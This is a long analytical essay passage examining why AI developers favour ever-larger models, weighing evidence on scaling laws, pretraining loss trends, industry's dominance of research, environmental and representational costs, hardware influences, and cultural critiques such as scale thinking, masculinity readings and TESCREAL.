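A scaling law predicts how a model will score on some measure, but people can disagree about whether a better score means a better model. Diaz and Madaio (2023), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, argue that the usual measures may not match how different groups judge a model's output. As datasets grow, they include text from more communities, whose preferences may conflict, and the resulting systems affect more people. A larger model could therefore score better without improving for some of the people who use it.

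Suppose, for example, that 95% of a test text is in American English and 5% is in Nigerian English. A larger model lowers the loss on the American text from 1.95 to 1.83 but raises it on the Nigerian text from 2.95 to 3.23. The average loss still falls from 2.0 to 1.9, so a chart of the average would hide the worse result on Nigerian English.

Chinchilla offers a small empirical test. Hoffmann and colleagues checked whether the model could work out which person a pronoun referred to in sentences about occupations. Compared with Gopher, its accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points for male pronouns, 8.3 for female pronouns and 9.2 for neutral ones. Accuracy improved for all three groups, though unevenly, as Diaz and Madaio would expect. Toxic language did not improve. An automatic classifier gave text from the two models almost the same average toxicity score, 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081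 for Gopher. This makes sense, since a model that predicts web text more accurately also predicts the insults in it more accurately.

Diaz and Madaio object to the choice of goal. If they are right, the claim that larger models work better is incomplete until it specifies which tasks they do better and for whom. But the objection does not show that developers chose loss as a measure because of who they are. Engineers had practical reasons to adopt it, since loss is easy to calculate, needs no human judges and has predicted success on a wide range of tasks.

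### The record in late 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of pretraining loss for its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the accompanying *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He proposes that companies use loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

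GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A newer model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The correct token typically received a probability of about 37% from GPT-3.5, 40% from GPT-4 and 47% from the newer model. OpenAI measured these losses on its own program code, so they are not comparable with the figures for Gopher and Chinchilla.

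Pretraining is still improving. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The improvement from GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but would take one year at the new rate.

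It is less clear that scale is the reason. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with compute it had not yet used. If so, the sudden acceleration came from both larger runs and better methods. gw offers this as the default explanation and does not claim to know that it is true.

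Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss on the chart hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet GPT-5.2 is far more capable. It scores 153 on a capability index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, while GPT-4 scores 126. Most of that gain must have come from something other than pretraining. Mowshowitz attributes it to later stages of training and to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Loss does not reflect these gains because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is now chief science officer at Anthropic and published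 that company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's.

Reasoning models sped up AI progress. Since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports an acceleration on three of four measures and links it to reasoning models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that when pretraining loss stays the same, the scores of open reasoning models on the index still rise about half as fast as those of the best open models. The margin of error is wide, from 35% to 75%, and the result may not hold for closed models.

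This history fits an instrumental motive quite well. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning, which scores 138 on the index, compared with 143 for o1, the reasoning model it had released two months earlier. OpenAI then put reasoning at the centre of its products. A company that valued large pretrained models above results would have had a reason to resist this change. But reasoning models also use a lot of compute, both for reinforcement learning and for generating long answers. As with Chinchilla, developers changed how they used compute without reducing the total.

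### Separating size from method

Comparing models of different sizes from the same family, which share most of their methods, gives a rough measure of the effect of size. Comparing models of similar size from different years gives a rough measure of the effect of better methods and data. Epoch AI's index allows both:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 7 billion | 96.0 |
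| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 109.7 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7 billion | 111.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | July 2024 | 8 billion | 115.4 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | July 2024 | 70 billion | 125.5 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 129.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 27 billion | 130.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 31 billion | 142.4 |

Within each model family, the larger model scores higher, but the gain shrinks as models grow, as Varoquaux and colleagues would expect. Llama 3.1 gained 10 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only 3.5 between 70 and 405 billion, which is within the margin of error. Better methods and data can quickly make up for a large difference in size. Mistral 7B roughly equalled LLaMA-65B seven months later with about a ninth of the parameters.

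The table doesn't show that the larger models were unnecessary. Developers often train small models to imitate the output of large ones, so a small model's success can depend on a large one. At any given date, a developer with good methods could still do better by using more compute.

More formal estimates also indicate that both algorithms and compute matter. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that once took 64 days of computing takes one day four years later. But they concluded that growth in compute had contributed even more to overall progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared training compute with the length of the tasks each model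 could complete within two families of open models. The relationship was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales and was the same for both families, despite their different methods. This is some of the better evidence that compute helps with useful work as well as with predicting text.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions could alter these estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the apparent progress in methods comes from better data, and that much of the rest comes from a few methods that work best at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the last point with made-up numbers. Dividing a model into a mixture of experts might save about 10% of the compute in a small training run, but three quarters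 of it in a run 100,000 times larger. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* cites experiments on methods from 2012 to 2023 in which the gains did grow with compute.

If this is right, size and method are hard to separate even in principle, because a developer has to train large models to benefit from the best methods. That strengthens the engineering case, but it also gives critics a reply similar to Dotan and Milli's point that a large training set favours deep learning. Companies with enormous computers test ideas on them, so they are more likely to find and keep the ideas that work well at that scale. Fewer people would have looked for a method that greatly improved small models but did nothing for large ones.

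## Who gains from large models and who pays

If the best methods only work well on large computers, the companies that own large computers have an advantage. Some critics think this advantage explains why scale became so prominent in AI research, which is an argument about interests rather than culture.

The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to win the AI race because they rent out the computing power that ever larger models need. They earn money from other developers' training runs, including the ones that fail. A company that only develops models has to pay for computing, but it can still gain from scale if customers will pay more for a better model or if the expense keeps out rivals. Thousands of organisations could train a competitive model if it cost $1 million, but only a handful could if it cost $1 billion.

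### How dependence shapes research

The best-known version of the argument is *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) by Meredith Whittaker, who organised workers at Google before leaving the company. She contends that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and compute that a few large companies controlled, not from scientific breakthroughs. Universities that want to study modern AI therefore depend on those companies, which gives the companies influence over what researchers study and what the public learns about the industry. Whittaker compares this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters.

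The claim about breakthroughs is only partly right. Many of the ideas behind AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, were decades old. But Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that adding parameters did little to improve LSTMs, an earlier type of network used for language, whereas transformers, the design behind today's language models, kept improving as they grew. A company probably couldn't have produced GPT-3 just by spending more on LSTMs. Google researchers first had to invent the transformer, in 2017, although having the computers to test it helped.

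In *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?*, Klein describes how the dependence works. Large-scale data collection and analysis is expensive, so organisations that expect a profit do most of it. The retailer Target could predict from its sales data which customers were pregnant, but there is too little medical data to predict which of them might die in childbirth. Governments and universities have left scholars to find their own money for computing, students and even salaries, and technology companies can supply it.

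The need for data can also change the research question. Historians usually study a particular period, but training MacBERTh, a language model for historical texts, required so much text that its developers used writing from 1450 to 1950.

Klein earlier co-wrote *Data Feminism*, which proposes that affected communities lead data projects, manage the money and own the data. A "limit case" would be a technology too expensive and too compromised for that approach. Klein has no definitive answer on whether large language models are one, but argues that refusing to build or improve a system can be productive. After Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found high error rates in software that guessed the gender of dark-skinned women, Buolamwini called for a ban on facial recognition rather than better training data, because more accurate software would probably mean more surveillance of Black and brown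 people.

Large companies have far more computing power than universities. ITPro Today reports that Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 graphics processors, while Stanford's natural language processing group had 68, a ratio of more than 5,000 to one. Nur Ahmed, who led a 2023 study in *Science* of industry's role, said that many researchers had abandoned lines of research because they felt they could not compete with industry, according to Today in the Markets. Some researchers leave academia for industry. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites an estimate that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to leave within a year than those with ten years' experience and average citations.

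All this is good evidence that universities have lost people and projects because of scale. These losses are effects of scale, so they can't explain why it first became important. But they may help keep it important, since fewer people remain outside industry to develop alternatives.

### What size costs, and whom

Bender and colleagues ask whether language models can be too big, and begin with the environment. They cite an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person emits about five tonnes a year. The estimate was much too high. Google engineers with details of the search later put the figure at 3.2 tonnes. Recent models have a far larger footprint. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of 72,816 tonnes for training xAI's Grok 4, about as much as 14,600 average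 people emit in a year.

Bender and colleagues argue that poor communities suffer most from climate change and benefit least from large models. Their examples are the residents of the Maldives, which may be underwater by 2100, and 800,000 people caught in floods in Sudan. Nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, or for Sudanese Arabic.

A single training run adds very little to either danger. Even Grok 4's emissions are about two millionths of the world's yearly total, so the argument is stronger for the industry as a whole. The point about language also has exceptions. Bender and colleagues themselves cite a study of a model trained on 104 languages. In four languages with little available text, it did better on some tasks than models trained on a single language with a similar amount of data.

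"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that a huge dataset is not necessarily representative. GPT-2's training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a much larger collection of web pages, keeping those that most resembled the earlier data. The developers of another large dataset, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, discarded every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual. This removed pornography, but also many pages by and for LGBTQ people.

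Collecting more text does not correct this kind of bias. If a group writes 10% of the pages on the web, and a filter keeps half of its pages but 80% of everyone else's, the group's share of the dataset falls to 6.5%. Collecting ten times as many pages and filtering them in the same way leaves the share at 6.5%.

Bender and colleagues recommend that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document. Otherwise they build up "documentation debt", where the dataset is too large to document afterwards.

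These arguments partly support step 3 of the cultural inference, the claim that a preference suits a particular group. Relatively wealthy English speakers gain more from large models, and other people bear more of the burdens. But those English speakers are a much larger group than AI developers, so the pattern does not show that large models suit developers in particular.

### Is size the right target?

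Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, endorsed most of the paper's content but thought its complaint about size was mistaken. A small model trained on bad text can be just as racist or sexist as a large one, and just as hard to interpret. A high parameter count doesn't necessarily mean high energy use either. Google's Switch-C had 1.6 trillion parameters but was one of the more computationally efficient models the paper listed. The 284-tonne estimate supports this objection, because the translation model was small by today's standards and nearly all the computation went into searching for its design.

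Gebru replied on social media that "size" included the size of the training data, and the paper's first sentence does define it that way. Goldberg answered that the paper then shows only that a large dataset does not guarantee quality, not that it is harmful. His answer overlooks two of the paper's arguments that depend on size. A larger dataset is harder to document, and a larger model costs more to retrain, so developers may let it fall behind as language and social attitudes change. A commenter on Goldberg's post added that outsiders need several graphics processors just to run many large models, which discourages them from studying the models' biases.

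Another reader pointed out that small datasets can also leave out minorities. Researchers often test fairness methods on a German credit dataset with only 1,000 entries. About 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority, live in Germany, so a random sample of 1,000 residents would include fewer than one Sorb on average.

Goldberg also complained that the paper took one side of a political question without acknowledging the other. The question is whether a model should reflect its training text as it is or the world as its builders think it should be. A program can't recognise slurs if its training text contained none, and a historian may want a model that preserves the prejudices of its sources. Several readers replied that Bender and her co-authors had not made the demands he was criticising. One added that web text is a poor record of how the world's people speak, so a model that reproduces it faithfully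 can still misrepresent them. Goldberg agreed that the data doesn't represent the world. He also accepted that some applications need to protect minorities, but thought developers could often do this outside the language model.

The dispute helps narrow the argument from interests. Most of the harms in the paper could occur even if every model were small, so they are weak evidence of who gains from size. The dependence on expensive computers is more relevant because it would largely disappear if models were small.

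### Industry's share of the field

Birhane and colleagues recorded who wrote and who funded the 100 influential papers in which they counted values. Several of their figures are easy to confuse:

| Share of papers with | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| An author from any company | 24% | 55% |
| An author from a big technology firm | 13% | 47% |
| An author or funding from any company | 45% | 79% |
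| An author or funding from a big technology firm | 21% | 66% |

A professor with a Google grant counts in the last two rows but not in the first two. The list of 15 "big tech" firms is broad enough to include OpenAI and Element AI, a Canadian start-up.

These percentages overstate companies' share of all research because the sample contains only highly cited papers, and papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as others, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023). Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of all papers at the same two conferences, in which the share with corporate authors rose from 10% at both in 2005 to 30% at ICML and 35% at NeurIPS in 2019.

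Companies dominate the building of large models. Ahmed found that their share of the biggest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, as Today in the Markets reports. In 2025, industry alone produced 87 of the 95 models that Epoch AI classed as notable, and academia alone produced one, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI chooses models for reasons such as record results, historical significance or high citation rates, so its list probably misses many small academic models.

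The rise has two plausible explanations. Companies may have pushed the field towards methods that suited them, or the methods may have become so expensive that only companies could pay for them. AlexNet fits the second explanation better, because a university team could still afford to build it and Google hired its creators the following year.

### Evidence that interests caused the preference

AI companies could gain from the preference for scale without having caused it. They have some control over research, so it is plausible that their interests caused the preference, but step 4 of the inference requires evidence that they did.

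The best evidence would be an internal document in which executives approved a larger model because rivals could not copy it, even though their engineers had advised that a smaller one would be enough. The nearest public example may be a fundraising document, reported on by TechCrunch in 2023, in which Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. Anthropic was clearly using the barrier to rivals as a selling point, but a company that simply trusted scaling laws could have told investors the same thing.

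Funding decisions can show whether a developer's belief in scale came before its commercial interest in it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that claimed to be free of any need for financial returns. In 2019 it created a profit-making arm, which it said would allow it "to rapidly increase our investments in compute and talent". Its belief in scale therefore came before much of the commercial interest. Later that year Microsoft, which sells cloud computing, invested $1 billion in OpenAI, so commercial interest could have reinforced the belief from then on.

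Public funding could provide a further test of whether companies' interests explain the preference for large models. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* recommends investing in public computing platforms so that academics can work on leading projects. If academics with free computing and no company ties also chose to build very large models, that explanation would be weaker.

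Evidence that a company suppressed research would also count. On 2 December 2020 Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics research group, announced on Twitter that the company had fired her over a disagreement about the Stochastic Parrots paper (Tech Brew, 2021). Google said it had accepted her resignation. Later that month Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research. These events are fairly direct evidence that a company with a stake in large models resisted criticism of them. But Google was already building such models, so they could help explain why the preference lasted, not how it began.

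Google was not consistent either. Three months earlier, Hooker (2020), who was working at Google, had questioned the "bigger is better" race in *The Hardware Lottery*. In 2022 Google's sister company DeepMind published the Chinchilla results, which showed every developer how to train a better model without more compute. A company that wanted size mainly as a barrier to rivals would have had good reason to keep those results secret.

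A stronger case would be a company that cancelled successful work on a cheap method because it would have let rivals catch up. The researchers Ahmed described instead gave up projects because they lacked the computers and engineers to compete.

### Chips made for video games

Hooker describes a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. This explanation does not depend on anyone's interests either.

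Much of the computation in a neural network is multiplying tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables gives a million results, and a computer can calculate each one without waiting for the others. Ordinary processors (CPUs) worked largely one step at a time and had to keep fetching data from memory, so they were too slow to train deep networks, which have many layers. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but deep networks were not widely accepted until decades later.

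Graphics processors greatly reduced the number of processors needed to train neural networks. Manufacturers had designed them for video games and animation, which, like neural networks, require many simple calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, Hooker notes, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four graphics processors.

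The makers of early graphics chips were not trying to help neural networks, so AI companies' interests can't explain this part of the history. However, the hardware lottery explains the success of neural networks better than it explains their size. Fast chips speed up small networks too, so developers still needed a reason to use the extra speed for larger models, such as better results or a higher place on a benchmark.

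Commercial interests have since become more important in chip design. When Hooker was writing, a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, so manufacturers concentrated on uses that already made money. Capsule networks, for example, were an attempt to fix weaknesses in standard vision models, such as difficulty with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on graphics processors and Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps. Text diffusion might prove better than today's transformers in the long run, but it lacks efficient hardware.

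A manufacturer's interest in designing chips for popular models affects which ideas are cheap to test, even if the manufacturer isn't trying to suppress other approaches. Researchers also have some influence. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that they can help create a market for unusual chips by writing software for them. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a losing idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

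### Small and open models

Many companies build small models and give models away, which they would have little reason to do if they valued size mainly because it kept others out. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families include models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and both companies let anyone download the weights, which are the trained parameters. Stanford HAI reports that unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release among notable models in 2025, after access through a company's online service.

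Small models can also compete with much larger ones on some tests. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI built OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data.

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed* that openness allows some scrutiny and reuse but does not by itself disturb the concentration of power in the largest companies. Someone who downloads a model still needs computers to run it, and may rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Whittaker co-founded the AI Now Institute and West helps to lead it, so their paper is not an independent endorsement of the other critics' views.

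Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument from interests harder to test. If closed models protect a company's lead and open ones extend its influence, either choice can be said to serve its interests. A more testable version would predict that companies renting out computers favour open models, which bring them customers, while companies selling access to a model keep its weights secret. Anthropic fits this prediction, but Moonshot AI does not, because it sells access to its large Kimi model and has also published the weights. Even so, few people who can download such a large model have the hardware to run it.

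## Readings of scale as ideology, business habit and masculinity

Commercial advantage does not fully explain why developers favour scale, because OpenAI's leaders believed in scale before there was much money in it. Critics have offered three cultural explanations: that developers think like start-up founders, that the taste for size is masculine, and that developers hold unusual beliefs about intelligence and the future. All three need evidence of what developers were thinking when they made their choices, and the best evidence is what they said or wrote. A resemblance between large models and something else is much weaker evidence, and a developer's connections to particular friends and funders are weaker still.

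### Growth as a virtue

Hanna and Park (2020), in *Against Scale*, argue that Silicon Valley has turned scalability from a useful trait into a moral good. A system is scalable if it can grow without changes to its basic parts, as when the software that serves a website's first thousand users can also serve a million. Hanna and Park call the resulting outlook "scale thinking" and give it three tenets:

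1. Scalability is morally good, because a scalable system serves more people with fewer resources, and anything else is wasteful.
2. Designing a scalable system requires quantification, which means turning what people do into numbers on a common measure.
3. Designers achieve scalability by finding a system's core measurable elements and adjusting them.

They quote Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who defined a start-up by its ability to grow and said that "a barbershop doesn't scale". A barbershop needs about twice as many barbers to cut twice as much hair. They also quote Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, who advised engineers to design for scalability from the start.

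Hanna and Park think this outlook fails people who differ from the typical user. In one of their examples, the owner of a salon for Black customers in a mostly white college town struggled to get her business listed on the review site Yelp. Yelp's app let customers "check in" at a business, but many of the salon's customers were reluctant to do so because they already felt watched too much.

Their counterexample is Bed-Stuy Strong, a mutual-aid network that distributed food and money in a Brooklyn neighbourhood during the Covid-19 pandemic. In mutual aid, community members meet each other's needs, so someone who volunteers one week may need help the next. The network's lead automation engineer said, "We're not looking for a system that scales." The developers looked for tools that would show how people's needs differed, for instance whether someone was elderly, had a weak immune system or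 lived with children.

This shows that capable engineers can reject scalability when they have another aim. But a network that depends on neighbours knowing each other can't quickly help a whole city. Another of Hanna and Park's examples, the free breakfasts that the Black Panther Party gave to children, partly weakens their argument. They note that the programme served as a model for a national school breakfast programme, so part of its value was that a government could scale it up.

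The evidence for the first tenet is thin. Graham distinguishes start-ups from other businesses but doesn't call barbershops worse, and Vogels was giving engineering advice. Graham also told founders to "do things that don't scale", although Hanna and Park reply that a start-up's eventual product still has to scale. Moral language about technology is easy to find elsewhere. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen calling the development of AI "a moral obligation", though he was praising AI rather than scalability.

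A larger difficulty is that Hanna and Park are writing about companies and services that grow, not models with more parameters. The two conflict in one respect, because a scalable service costs little for each extra customer, whereas a larger model costs more to run for every customer. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so going from 7 billion to 70 billion active parameters raises the work from 14 billion to 140 billion operations per token. A founder who cared only about keeping the cost of each extra customer low would therefore choose the smaller model.

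One better connection is that engineers can enlarge a transformer without redesigning it, which closely matches Hanna and Park's definition of scalability. Kaplan and colleagues found, for example, that a network's exact depth and width matter little. The second connection is the cost of training, which a company pays once. If training costs $100 million, that is $100 per user for a service with a million users but only $1 per user for one with 100 million. A company that already expects a worldwide audience will find the bill easier to accept, and it has a reason to build one general product for everybody.

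Start-up habits could explain why developers wanted general-purpose models, which benefit from size. This is a plausible argument from economics and analogy, but it needs evidence that the people who chose large models reasoned this way.

### How OpenAI chose scale

Sam Altman personally links start-ups and large models, since he was president of Y Combinator before he led OpenAI full-time, but this is only an association. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, offers much better evidence. Hao was the first journalist to profile the company and spoke with many of its workers, according to an interview transcribed by The Singju Post. According to a review in The Nation (2025), she blames the pursuit of scale for the problems at OpenAI and in the wider industry.

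IBM's *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’* summarises Hao's account of scaling as a belief that OpenAI's leaders shared for different reasons. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, believed that a large enough neural network with enough data would develop humanlike intelligence. Altman saw exponential scaling as the fastest route to dominance. Greg Brockman, the company's president, concentrated on the engineering that would make this scaling possible.

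In an interview, *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, she also says that OpenAI could instead have developed new algorithms, or improved existing ones to need less data and compute. That would have been slower, and OpenAI had defined the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a winner-takes-all race. AGI usually means a system that can match or surpass people at most intellectual tasks.

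This account is the most direct evidence for step 4 of the cultural inference, the claim that an interest or outlook caused the preference, because it explains why the people who made the decision passed over another approach.

But the account does not point to a single culture. Sutskever's reason was a scientific prediction, Altman's was commercial and Brockman's was practical, and any one of them might have been enough. Sutskever also had evidence for his view. As one of the creators of AlexNet, he had already seen a large network trained on a large dataset beat the methods that most experts preferred. Someone with quite different values might have drawn the same conclusion from that result.

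Hao writes that everything OpenAI did was "the opposite of inevitable", and attributes it to the company's billionaire backers, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. In 2017, more than two years before OpenAI published its scaling laws, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published evidence that error falls predictably as training data grows. OpenAI may therefore have differed from others in its readiness to bet so much money on scaling. Hao argues that rivals including Google, Meta and Anthropic then made similar choices. If they did so to keep up, their large models are evidence of competition but little evidence of what their own engineers value.

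The alternative was also slower, by Hao's own account, so it was a good substitute only for a developer who was not in a race. OpenAI believed it was in one, and its choice of large models followed fairly sensibly from that belief, so the belief reveals more about its culture than the choice does.

### Size as a masculine fantasy

In *Data Feminism*, D'Ignazio and Klein (2020) coined "Big Dick Data", which they present as a formal academic term, for big data projects with masculine "fantasies of world domination". They say such projects ignore context, fetishise size and exaggerate their capabilities.

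Their example is GDELT, a database that a computer program compiles from news reports around the world. In April 2014 the militant group Boko Haram kidnapped 276 girls and young women from a school in Chibok, Nigeria. The news site FiveThirtyEight then used GDELT to report that kidnappings in Nigeria were soaring, with more than 3,608 kidnappings of young women in 2013 alone. The political scientist Erin Simpson pointed out that GDELT relied mainly on media reports, and the site had to retract the story.

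GDELT's program merged some reports of the same event but missed many. If 500 outlets report one kidnapping and the program merges 200 of the reports into a single event, the database will still contain 301 kidnappings. Adding more newspapers would make the count worse, so a larger dataset can be less accurate. GDELT's documentation stated that the database would not include an event twice, but a related research paper explained that the program removed duplicates only within each publication.

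GDELT's publicity supports the charge of boundless ambition. GDELT promised "a single massive network that captures what's happening around the world", including how the world was feeling each day. But nothing in the publicity concerns gender. D'Ignazio and Klein add that part by analogy, through a joke about men and size. They also say that GDELT is not very different from many other online data sources, and describe spreadsheets from the city government of São Paulo that few outsiders could interpret. Although those spreadsheets involved no fantasy of world domination, they also lacked context, because governments had money to publish data but not to explain it.

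The phrase was about data projects, so applying it to parameter counts extends its meaning. The number of records in GDELT was a poor guide to how many kidnappings had happened, whereas a model's parameter count does help to predict its loss. Developers can boast about either kind of size, as Moonshot arguably does with its "3T-class" label, but making a model larger usually improves its performance.

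In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) extend the criticism to foundation models, which are large general models that people adapt to many uses. They accuse computer science of "masculinist fantasies of foundational models" and sum these up as "one model to rule them all". They don't attribute the slogan to any developer, so it is their own description of the field.

Klein and D'Ignazio also think it is no coincidence that a group dominated by white men set AI apart as a more exclusive field after computing had begun to admit more women. At Harvey Mudd College in California, for example, the share of women among computer science students rose above 50% in less than a decade. Their argument would be stronger with dates and figures showing that AI separated from the rest of computing where and when women arrived. AlexNet's victory in 2012 is a simpler explanation for why so many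 researchers moved into AI at about that time.

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), philosophers who are optimistic about AI, describe the same attachment to one big model in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, but they don't mention masculinity. They attribute it to scaling laws, which gave developers a recipe for improving a single model, and to benchmarks, which rank single models and where the top place brings publicity, investors and staff. They also point out that forecasters try to date "the" first AGI, as if there would be only one.

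Singer and Garzino Demo would prefer teams of AI agents that approach problems differently. They draw an analogy with research on stomach ulcers, where early studies suggested that excess acid was the cause and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept pursuing the bacterial theory, which turned out to be right. A single model, or many copies of it, could settle on a wrong answer as most ulcer researchers did. However, the agents in a diverse team could all be very large models, so the proposal avoids reliance on a single model without ruling out scale.

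Fei-Fei Li's plan for ImageNet is also hard to reconcile with the masculinity reading. The plan was as all-encompassing as any in AI, and it came from a woman whom powerful people in the field discouraged.

A defender of this reading could reply that "masculinist" describes a style, which women can adopt and men can reject. That is reasonable, but then the number of men in AI is no longer evidence for the reading. The defender would have to show that AI researchers reward size the way other male-dominated groups reward bravado. Data on whether men and women in AI choose different research topics would help only indirectly.

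Klein and D'Ignazio's best evidence is a project that D'Ignazio worked on with activists across the Americas who record feminicides, the gender-related killings of women and girls. Together they designed a program that finds relevant news articles. The activists did not want to automate the whole process, partly because no single definition of feminicide fits every place and partly because they saw the work as a way to honour the dead. Human rights groups around the world now use the program.

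The comparison with GDELT is unusually fair because both programs search the news for violence. The activists had people decide what counted as a case, the kind of check that might have caught the Chibok error. Their outlook clearly affected the design, but it is less clear that gender explains the difference. Anyone who needed an accurate record of individual deaths would have had reason to check each one, and a global database could not give every event that much attention.

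### TESCREAL and its critics

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres asked in a 2024 paper why so many companies want to build AGI. Their answer is a group of ideologies that they call TESCREAL, after the initials of its seven members:

- **Transhumanism** favours using technology to enhance human beings, for example by extending life indefinitely.
- **Extropianism** looks forward to settling space and creating minds very different from ours.
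- **Singularitarianism** expects people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, is close to extropianism.
- **Rationalism** is a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason and make decisions.
- **Effective altruism** is a community that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good.
- **Longtermism** holds that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

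Gebru and Torres argue that much of the motivation for AGI is rooted in twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, states this thesis on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

The goal of AGI links ideology to scale. A system that is supposed to do everything has no defined use, so its developers have no natural point at which to stop adding data and compute. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, names DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies racing to build AGI. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system for safety without knowing what it is for, and they recommend building systems with well-defined uses instead.

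*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, lists three kinds of evidence: writings by leading supporters of AGI, reporting on who funded what, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. The writings are direct evidence of what their authors believed, and the funding is useful evidence too. Jaan Tallinn, an investor whom Gebru and Torres associate with the bundle, has long worried that AI could cause human extinction. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which is one way that beliefs about the distant future contributed to the funding of large models.

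The argument from eugenics is much weaker, because people can use an idea without sharing the aims of those who developed it. A hospital statistician who uses Karl Pearson's methods today is not advancing his eugenics. Besides tracing the history of ideas, Gebru and Torres quote offensive statements by prominent figures. Those statements are evidence about the people who made them, but using them to explain why an engineer at another company wants to build a trillion-parameter model is guilt by association.

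Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone who builds AGI holds these views, but maintain that the ideologies drive the race. Both can be true if the founders and funders are believers and everyone else works for them. In that case, a typical engineer's work on a large model is weak evidence of what that engineer believes.

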